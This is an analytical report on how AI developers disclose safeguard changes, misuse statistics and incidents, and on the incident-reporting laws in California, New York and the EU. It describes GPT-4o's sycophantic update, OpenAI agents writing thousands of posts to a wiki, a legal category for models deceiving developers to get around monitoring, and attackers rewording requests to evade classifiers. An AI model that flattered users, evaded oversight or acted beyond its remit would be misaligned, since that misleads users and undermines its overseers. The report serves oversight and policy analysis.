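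## Telling users when a model or its safeguards change

When a developer fixes a jailbreak, its customers may start getting different answers from a model with the same name. A programmer who used Fable 5 to debug code in early June could find in July that more requests went to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had retrained a classifier in between. Makers of ordinary software describe such changes in patch notes. AI developers announce only some of them, so users often can't tell whether a worse answer comes from the model, a safeguard or their own prompt.

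### What can change under the same name

Anthropic gives each version of a model its own ID, such as claude-opus-4-8, and promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind an ID never change. OpenAI also uses aliases, which are names that point to the newest version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without renaming it, and programmers could use the new version through the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest.

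A model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the software around the model, which includes the safety classifiers and the router that directs requests. Anthropic tells programmers that if a model starts behaving differently under the same ID, the most likely cause is an update to this software. A developer can also edit the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), change a classifier's threshold, choose another fallback model or rewrite its usage policy, which determines what counts as misuse.

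OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover many of these changes on one page. Anthropic divides its announcements among its *Release notes* for the Claude apps, its *Claude Platform release notes* for programmers, blog posts and help pages.

| What can change | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each new version gets a new ID | Some models change under the same name, with an entry in the release notes |
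| System prompt | Publishes one version for each current model, with dated changes | Describes some changes in the release notes |
| Misuse classifiers | Blog posts on two large changes to Fable 5; a dated line on a help page for one of them | No entry in the model release notes up to August 2026 |
| Fallback and routing | Help page with the current rules but no history | Mentions some changes in the release notes |
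| Written rules | No entry on the usage policy in the app release notes in the year to November 2026 | Summarises changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave |

Someone who reads only the release notes for the Claude apps would miss important changes to Fable 5's safeguards. The July 1 entry announces the model's return but doesn't mention the retrained hacking classifier. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, but that day's only entry is about a security scanner for plugins.

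Anthropic seems to have changed one fallback rule without a dated notice. An earlier version of its help page listed attempts to copy the Fable models' abilities among the requests that fall back to a weaker model. According to the current page, attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a refusal with no fallback.

Published system prompts show how useful a dated record can be. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that checks Anthropic's prompts once a day and highlights every difference. One difference was that Fable 5.1 had new instructions on illegal drugs. But Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers only a version for some chats with web search turned off. Fable 5.1's answers to Willison's questions described rules for ending abusive conversations that did not appear in the published prompt.

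### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping people develop rival frontier models, for instance by building the systems that train them. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards.

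Under this safeguard, Fable 5 kept answering requests about frontier AI development but gave deliberately weaker help, without triggering the visible fallback used for hacking and biology. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that it could alter the user's prompt, retrain a small number of weights, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected these changes to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. At a company with 10 million conversations a day, 0.03 per cent would be 3,000 conversations.

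Anthropic had disclosed the rule in a 319-page document but did not tell users when it applied the rule to them. Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model covertly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere.

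Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that people using AI to study cancer would get worse help too. Anthropic had described a much narrower target, but users could not check how accurately Anthropic hit it. A wrongly weakened answer would look like an ordinary bad answer, so users would not know to complain. Researchers who compared Fable 5 with other models could also have underestimated its abilities without knowing that its answers had been weakened.

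Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, rewording a request until it is no longer flagged. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives.

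This reasoning is plausible, but secrecy probably works poorly against the people Anthropic had in mind. Engineers at a rival laboratory can run the code they get and compare it with another model's. An honest user whom the classifier flagged by mistake has much less reason to suspect anything.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Programmers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Any increase may have been temporary. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, although it didn't publish the rates.

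The visible fallback did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Mowshowitz thought a company could legitimately withhold help from its competitors, and considered only the secrecy a serious mistake. Both wanted users to know when this happens.

Anthropic recorded the reversal in the system card's changelog and listed the sections it had rewritten. It also removed the original description of the safeguard, so readers who want the exact wording have to look for copies that outsiders kept. A change record is more useful if it keeps the old text next to the new.

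### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already promised better notice after a failed update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

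OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and a small trial with users had gone well.

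The release note of April 25 had described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It didn't mention the new use of thumbs-up ratings. Knowing about that might have led users to suspect flattery sooner. OpenAI admitted that the notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

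OpenAI has mostly kept the first promise, as far as its release notes show. The notes include changes as small as an adjustment to GPT-4o's instructions for creating images. But OpenAI released one version of o4-mini without an entry in the notes. It withdrew that version in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

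On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third. The entry that disclosed this is dated February 4, 25 days later. A programmer or researcher who noticed worse answers in January could have spent weeks looking for the cause in their own work.

Both changes appear in the notes because OpenAI at least partly reversed them. Any other unannounced changes that it kept would not appear there.

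The record on disclosing known limitations is worse. OpenAI did warn of occasional unexpected changes in tone and pitch when it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025. But when it updated its Instant models in February, March and May 2026, it described improvements in tone and style without mentioning any weaknesses. Some updates may have had no known weaknesses, but users can't tell from the notes whether OpenAI looked for any.

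### What a useful change notice would contain

A change notice should let users work out whether a change affects them and let outsiders judge whether it made the model safer. A notice for the August biology update could look like this, with blanks for figures that Anthropic has not published:

| Field | Draft notice | Did Anthropic's announcement include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 6, 2026, on Anthropic's own services; later on other companies' cloud platforms | Partly: the post is dated August 7, and a help page gives the rest |
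| Version | Claude Fable 5, biology classifier version [number] | Partly: it names the model but gives the classifier no version |
| Harm area | Biological weapons | Yes |
| Reason | The old classifier blocked too many harmless questions about health and biology | Yes |
| Effect on missed harm | On the same harmful test requests, the old classifier missed [x] per cent and the new one misses [y] per cent | No |
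| Effect on false positives | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in tests; wrongful blocks fell by [z] per cent | Partly: it gives only the fall in fallbacks |
| Known limits | Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still triggers a fallback, as do some harmless questions | Yes |
| Appeal | Use "Send feedback" in the apps or the appeal form for API requests | Partly: it invites feedback but doesn't explain how to appeal |

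The classifier needs its own version number because Anthropic can replace it without changing the model's ID. Readers could then see immediately which classifier a published test result, such as FAR.AI's from July, applies to. Anthropic should also give the date of the change on each platform, since a customer using Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud could still have had the old classifier on August 7.

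The most serious omission is a figure for the effect on missed harm. In its June notice about the hacking classifier, Anthropic reported how often the classifier blocked Amazon's technique but gave no figure for the extra false positives. In both cases, the company quantified the benefit but described the drawback only in words.

Anthropic has offered app users feedback buttons and API customers an appeal form for challenging mistaken flags, according to the developer thread copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Feedback can improve the classifier for everyone, but a researcher whose project has stopped also needs a decision about that project. A notice should therefore state who reviews appeals and how soon the user can expect an answer.

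Users could tire of reading frequent notices, since a developer may adjust its classifiers many times a year. A public log in a standard format would reduce this problem, because outsiders could build tools like Willison's that pick out the changes a particular user cares about.

### Whether notices help attackers

Notices can help attackers. If a company announces that it has narrowed its biology classifier, someone whose requests were blocked before the change knows to try them again. If it publishes the classifier's exact threshold or the phrases that trigger it, an attacker can work out how to disguise a request without first sending suspicious ones that monitoring might detect.

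Most of the fields in the draft are much less sensitive. If fallbacks are visible, an attacker can detect a classifier change by repeating old requests. Publishing a miss rate of 5 per cent would reveal that some harmful requests get through, but not which ones, as long as the test requests stay secret. It could still help an attacker choose the company with the weakest safeguards, although public comparisons such as FAR.AI's already make that possible. Honest users gain more from a notice than attackers do, because they don't usually test safeguards systematically.

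Delaying the notice makes sense when a safeguard has a gap the developer hasn't fixed. Suppose an update accidentally stops a classifier from checking requests in Portuguese. Announcing this the same day would invite misuse, so the developer should fix the classifier first and publish the notice afterwards, by a fixed deadline, as software companies do under an embargo. Delaying notice of ordinary changes leaves users searching for the cause of a problem the developer could have explained.

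For most changes, a same-day notice without technical detail is the better choice. It can give the date, the subject and whether the safeguard became stricter or looser, and leave out prompts, thresholds and test questions. The notice still has to be specific enough to be useful. OpenAI told users in an April 2025 note that GPT-4o had changed, but they could hardly have recognised the model's flattery from the description.

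Confidential notice lets outside evaluators see details that would help attackers if published. In June Anthropic promised to share with the US government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. An evaluator with the harmful test requests could check the miss rates that the public notice leaves out. But confidential notice doesn't help a programmer whose software has stopped working, and the public may learn only what the company chooses to pass on. In June, for example, Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable verdict on its safeguards but none of the test results.

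Developers can combine these approaches by publishing a basic notice on the day of a change and giving evaluators the sensitive measurements. The evaluators should be free to announce whether the safeguard became weaker, even if they must keep the test requests secret.

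## What companies publish about misuse

Users may notice from a model's answers that a safeguard has changed, but they depend on what the company publishes to learn how many people misuse the model and how many of those the developer catches. Companies mostly publish reports on selected cases and a few totals, such as the number of accounts they have banned.

### Who publishes what

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared how developers report misuse as part of an index of their safety practices. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic published misuse reports regularly and that Google had published one. Meta published quarterly reports on threats to its social networks but none on its AI models. xAI had said it aimed to be transparent about its risk policies but had not said whether this would include misuse reports.

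| Publication | How often | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threat reports | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 | Security firms and victims, for parts of some cases |
| OpenAI's threat reports | February, June and October 2025, then February 2026, plus reports on single campaigns | The same |
| Google's report on misuse of Gemini | January 2025 | The same |
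| Anthropic's bans and appeals | Every six months | Nobody without access to its records |
| Anthropic's child-safety reports | Every six months | The US centre that receives them |
| Anthropic's government data requests | Every six months | Each agency, for its own requests |

OpenAI also publishes figures on government requests and child safety, according to the campaign site No AI Lockout.

Promises to keep publishing are vague. When Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, the web page with these totals, it called them its "first periodic report", and it has published updates every six months since. The hub gives no interval for threat reports, and ten months passed between the last two. One set of figures has a firmer basis, because EU law requires Anthropic to fill in standard templates on content moderation for some features of Claude. Anthropic released the completed templates alongside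 its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Standard templates also make it easier to compare companies.

### What 11.4 million bans mean

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
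|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The total can include bans for reasons other than misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and use from countries it doesn't serve (Anthropic, 2026). A ban on a student who hid her location to get help with an essay may therefore count the same as a ban on someone who wrote ransomware.

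The wider description came before the eightfold rise in 2026, so it can't explain the rise by itself. Anthropic may have gained users, attracted more fake accounts, improved its detection or enforced its regional limits more strictly. Without a breakdown by reason, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered.

The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. If a successful appeal means that the ban was wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, or 0.4 per cent of all the accounts it banned. But only about one ban in 29 was appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes.

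The true number is probably well below that, since a person with 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Some innocent people also switch to a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic could narrow the range cheaply by having staff review a random sample of a few thousand unappealed bans.

### Child-safety reports and police requests

Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It reported 613 items in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, then filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. In mid-2025 the only detection method it described was hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. It has since added a classifier for images that nobody has catalogued.

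The classifier accounts for little of the growth, because hash matching alone produced 12,614 of the latest reports. The trend is harder to read because the unit changed from items to reports, and one report may cover several items. The three categories Anthropic lists for 2026 add up to 254 fewer than its total.

Government requests are far rarer. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It received 20 demands for details such as names and email addresses and provided data for seven of them. It reports US national security requests only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for all of 2024.

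These figures cover police requests to Anthropic, but not how often Anthropic contacts the police unprompted, which was the issue in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's count of its referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is more useful for that question.

### The missing denominators

The number of accounts a company bans is not enough to estimate how much misuse there is. A company that bans 800 accounts for developing malware may have caught 80 per cent of 1,000 abusers, leaving 200 active, or 1 per cent of 80,000, leaving 79,200. If it bans 1,600 accounts the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

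Threat reports show what attackers can do with a model, but not how many people try to misuse it, because companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

Only one misuse case in the same report, an instance of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. The stronger safeguards on those models may explain this, but readers could easily infer too much from the lack of other cases. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and was offline for part of that time. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

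Anthropic has published one figure as a share of a total, in the documents it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Revenue for the first half alone was $16.3 billion, so these customers paid at least $814 million over the nine months.

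That percentage isn't a misuse rate either. It combines harmful use with commercial breaches, which could include reselling access, and a few heavy users can account for much of the revenue. It also appears to cover only customers whose access Anthropic later restricted, so it would leave out anyone the company never caught. Still, it shows that Anthropic can express rule-breaking as a share of its total business when it has to inform investors. It also points to a conflict of interest, since the company earns money from abusers until it bans them.

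### Figures that would help

Outsiders could judge a monitoring system much better from seven regular figures, broken down by type of harm where possible.

| Figure | What it would show | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined, and traffic left out | How much misuse the company could have noticed | About 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not check |
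| Flags | How often the safeguards intervene | Fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions at launch |
| Confirmed cases | How much misuse reviewers found | 11.4 million Anthropic bans, for all reasons together |
| Time to detection and repair | How long abusers could continue | About three weeks of use in one stolen-key case |
| False positives | How many harmless requests the system blocks | Refusal of 0.05 per cent of real traffic in one Anthropic system, including correct refusals |
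| Successful appeals | How many wrongful bans the company reversed | 42,000 at Anthropic in six months |
| Share of planted abuse caught | How much the company misses | Jailbreak bounties, which mainly test live classifiers |

The first figure matters because a good catch rate means little if the system doesn't check some of the traffic. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's disclosure. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, which reduces the danger. But a miss rate measured only on checked traffic would have left out all of these chats.

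A company can estimate how much abuse it misses by having testers open ordinary-looking accounts and use them as criminals would, without telling the investigators. Suppose the testers run 200 accounts and the company catches 40, or 20 per cent. If it also banned 800 real abusers in that period, there were probably about 4,000 in total. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,500 through chance alone.

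The estimate is likely to be too low, because testers can only imitate tricks they know. The company can make a second estimate from outside leads. If security firms and victims report 50 abusers and the company had already flagged 20 of them, it had caught 40 per cent of that group. These abusers may be unusually careless or unusually skilled, so the two estimates may differ. If they differ widely, the company would at least know not to rely on either.

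Details that would help criminals could go only to outside evaluators. Incentives are a bigger obstacle, because a company that reports catching 20 per cent of planted abuse looks worse than a competitor that reports nothing. Companies would have more reason to publish such figures if they all agreed to start on the same day with the same test.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

None of the main voluntary commitments requires these figures. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House, two of which directly concern misuse after release.

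The companies promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices, which could also pass on information about threats such as attempts to get around safeguards. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members, including those four companies, signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By late 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute could not establish how the members used the agreement.

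They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. In August 2024, more than a year later, Anthropic was still testing its reward programme for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty, but it can reasonably claim to have kept the promise, which allowed companies to extend an existing programme.

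Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to assess those risks throughout a model's life, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to define the level of risk they would not accept. Anthropic, Google and xAI have published frameworks, and Anthropic released its first version in September 2023. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out these frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company that publishes no misuse figures could rely on either exception.

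The G7's October 2023 code of conduct is more direct, because it asks developers to look for patterns of misuse after deployment. Its wording is still loose, so developers can easily meet it and compliance is hard to check. In its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) links its post-deployment monitoring to this code and not to the Seoul commitments. As evidence, it cites regular updates to its usage policy and classifiers, and it lists the channels through which outsiders can report problems. It gives no measurements of how well the monitoring works.

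### What the transparency indices measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an independent attempt to score companies on their openness. It checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each describing a piece of information that a company should disclose. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

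The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36. The 2025 edition introduced indicators on monitoring and usage data. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

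Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and more, except for two items that concern the monitoring of misuse. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave enough information about its bug bounty for AI flaws and about how long it keeps data and when it deletes it. Anthropic has since published much more about retention, as part of the 30-day rule for Fable 5.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators and scored several companies for the first time, some of which did badly. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they once made public. Scores also depend heavily on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

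More fundamentally, the index rewards disclosure regardless of what it reveals. A company that reported catching only 1 per cent of misuse would deserve credit for openness, even though its monitoring would be terrible. The Future of Life Institute's list has a similar weakness. It records that a company has published misuse reports but gives little indication of how much misuse they omit.

### OpenAI sets itself a deadline

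The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI published one for misalignment incidents in September 2026, after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for ten years. OpenAI's AI agents had written to the site. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish reporting rules within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

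OpenAI kept the promise 11 days later with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains which incidents the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will contain. It also released six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. All six incidents concern unexpected or worrying behaviour by models, so the reports add nothing to the public record on misuse by customers.

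OpenAI had argued that AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had already signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Although "within weeks" was a loose deadline, it let anyone check whether OpenAI delivered the framework it had publicly promised.

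A developer could set a similar deadline for misuse, for example by promising to publish a summary of every serious case within 60 days. The period should start at the first flag, because a deadline counted from the day the company confirmed the case would not limit how long it could investigate. Outsiders would still be less likely to notice a missed deadline than in the wiki incident, where the agents left thousands of posts on a public site. Misuse in private conversations often leaves no public trace, so someone independent would need access to the company's records to check the dates.

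## What the law requires developers to report

While OpenAI chose its own rules for reporting misalignment, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have set binding deadlines for reporting incidents. These deadlines cover only very serious incidents, so most of the misuse that companies find falls outside these laws.

As of December 2026, two of the three laws are in force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the Act the European Commission could fine those models' developers from August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendment in March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted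 a law that includes incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
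- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Misuse would normally have to fit the second form. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight; or escape control.

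California excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't qualify for this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. But the same answer might score zero for capability gain on a severity scale that counts other companies' models as tools attackers already have, as Anthropic's draft does for hacking.

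New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The EU uses a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

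| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
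| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Large developers' safety frameworks; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | At least large developers' safety frameworks | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

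Both states give a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version of this rule. New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

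The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of the model's own security, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines, but for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

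California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If an attack goes unnoticed for three months, the developer can report it three and a half months after it began and still be on time. The deadline therefore speeds up reporting but not detection.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too. Its maximum fine is $1 million, which equals about 16 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, based on the company's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Three per cent of that half-year's revenue would be about $490 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes New York's fines, which are closer to California's.

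### Four events under the three laws

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An extortion campaign run with a model | Usually no | Possibly, if the harm is serious |
| A universal jailbreak found by a researcher, with no known harm | No | No |
| A biological weapons query that the safeguards blocked | No | No |
| A mass shooting by a banned user | No, if the model only talked to the attacker | Possibly, if the model contributed |

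**The extortion campaign.** The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report stole payment card records and tried to extort a technology company. California's SB 53 covers a crime like this only if the model commits it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not define "meaningful", so if a criminal picks the victims and an AI agent does everything else, a court could decide either way.

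The damage must also exceed $1 billion in a single incident. Suppose a gang extorts 60 companies and each loses $20 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each break-in is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list how to separate one incident from the next as one of the field's open problems.

SB 53 also leaves unclear whether the harm itself must reach the threshold. The law covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attack injures only 12 people. The developer could argue that no catastrophe occurred, while the state could argue that the risk was catastrophic and did cause harm. The state's reading seems better suited to a law intended to give early warning, but no court has decided the question.

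EU law has no dollar threshold and also counts indirect harm. If the gang shut down a hospital's systems and patients suffered serious harm, the developer would probably have to report it. Whether it would have to report a theft that only cost a company money depends on what counts as serious harm to property.

The fourth form of critical safety incident doesn't require injury or damage, but it does require a model to deceive its developer. In a jailbreak, a person tricks the model, so SB 53's incident rules would not have required Anthropic to report the universal jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June, even though the federal government considered the risk serious enough to restrict the model.

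Other parts of SB 53 could still apply. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could violate this rule if it kept advertising that nobody had found a universal jailbreak after learning of one. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer has committed in its framework to fixing universal jailbreaks, failing to fix one could be a violation.

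The blocked query harmed nobody, so none of the three laws requires an incident report. The states' 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, far fewer than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Even 60 deaths would not qualify unless the model had also done one of the three things listed in the definition, which do not include discussing violence or giving advice about guns.

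In the EU a single death is enough, so a similar shooting there might be reportable, but it is hard to decide whether the AI system indirectly led to it. The case for reporting is strong if the model helped the attacker plan, but if it only wrote violent stories months earlier, a developer could reasonably argue that it played no part.

A report after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would also have come too late for the victims. OpenAI's reviewers had seen the warning signs eight months before the shooting, and none of these incident rules would have required the company to tell anyone then.

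### Mismatched definitions

These differences also make incident counts hard to compare, since one count could rise while another fell and both could be correct. Sidhu and colleagues examined both legal definitions and those used by public databases. The AI Incident Database includes alleged near harm, while the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. If police arrested a man before he could use a poison that a model had helped him make, the database could record the case, but the OECD's definition would probably exclude it.

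Some researchers want developers to report every incident, including near misses. This could reveal problems that look minor one at a time, but it could also overwhelm the office that has to read the reports. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so a duty to report each banned account would be useless without a way to sort the reports.

A narrower duty would be more practical. It could cover, for example, universal jailbreaks above an agreed severity, even if nobody has used them. Regulators would then hear about a dangerous weakness while the developer still had time to fix it.

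Even reports of the same incident can differ. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes a field for when an incident ended, but doesn't define the end. One company might give the day it repaired its model and another the day the harm stopped, so their response times wouldn't be comparable.

Relying on developers' monitoring would also leave gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These incidents were operational problems rather than misuse, but they show why reports from outsiders matter. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although its emergency office is only required to review developers' reports.

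### The June executive order and Gold Eagle

Federal law does not impose a comparable duty on developers to report misuse. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

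Developers can volunteer to have their models assessed and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government can also help them choose those partners. The order says that nothing in its section on this voluntary process authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But the order doesn't prevent the government from using other laws, and the June 12 restrictions on Fable 5 relied on export controls.

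The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government named Gold Eagle and launched in mid-July. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, verify reports and get repairs to the people who need them. It is not a jailbreak clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

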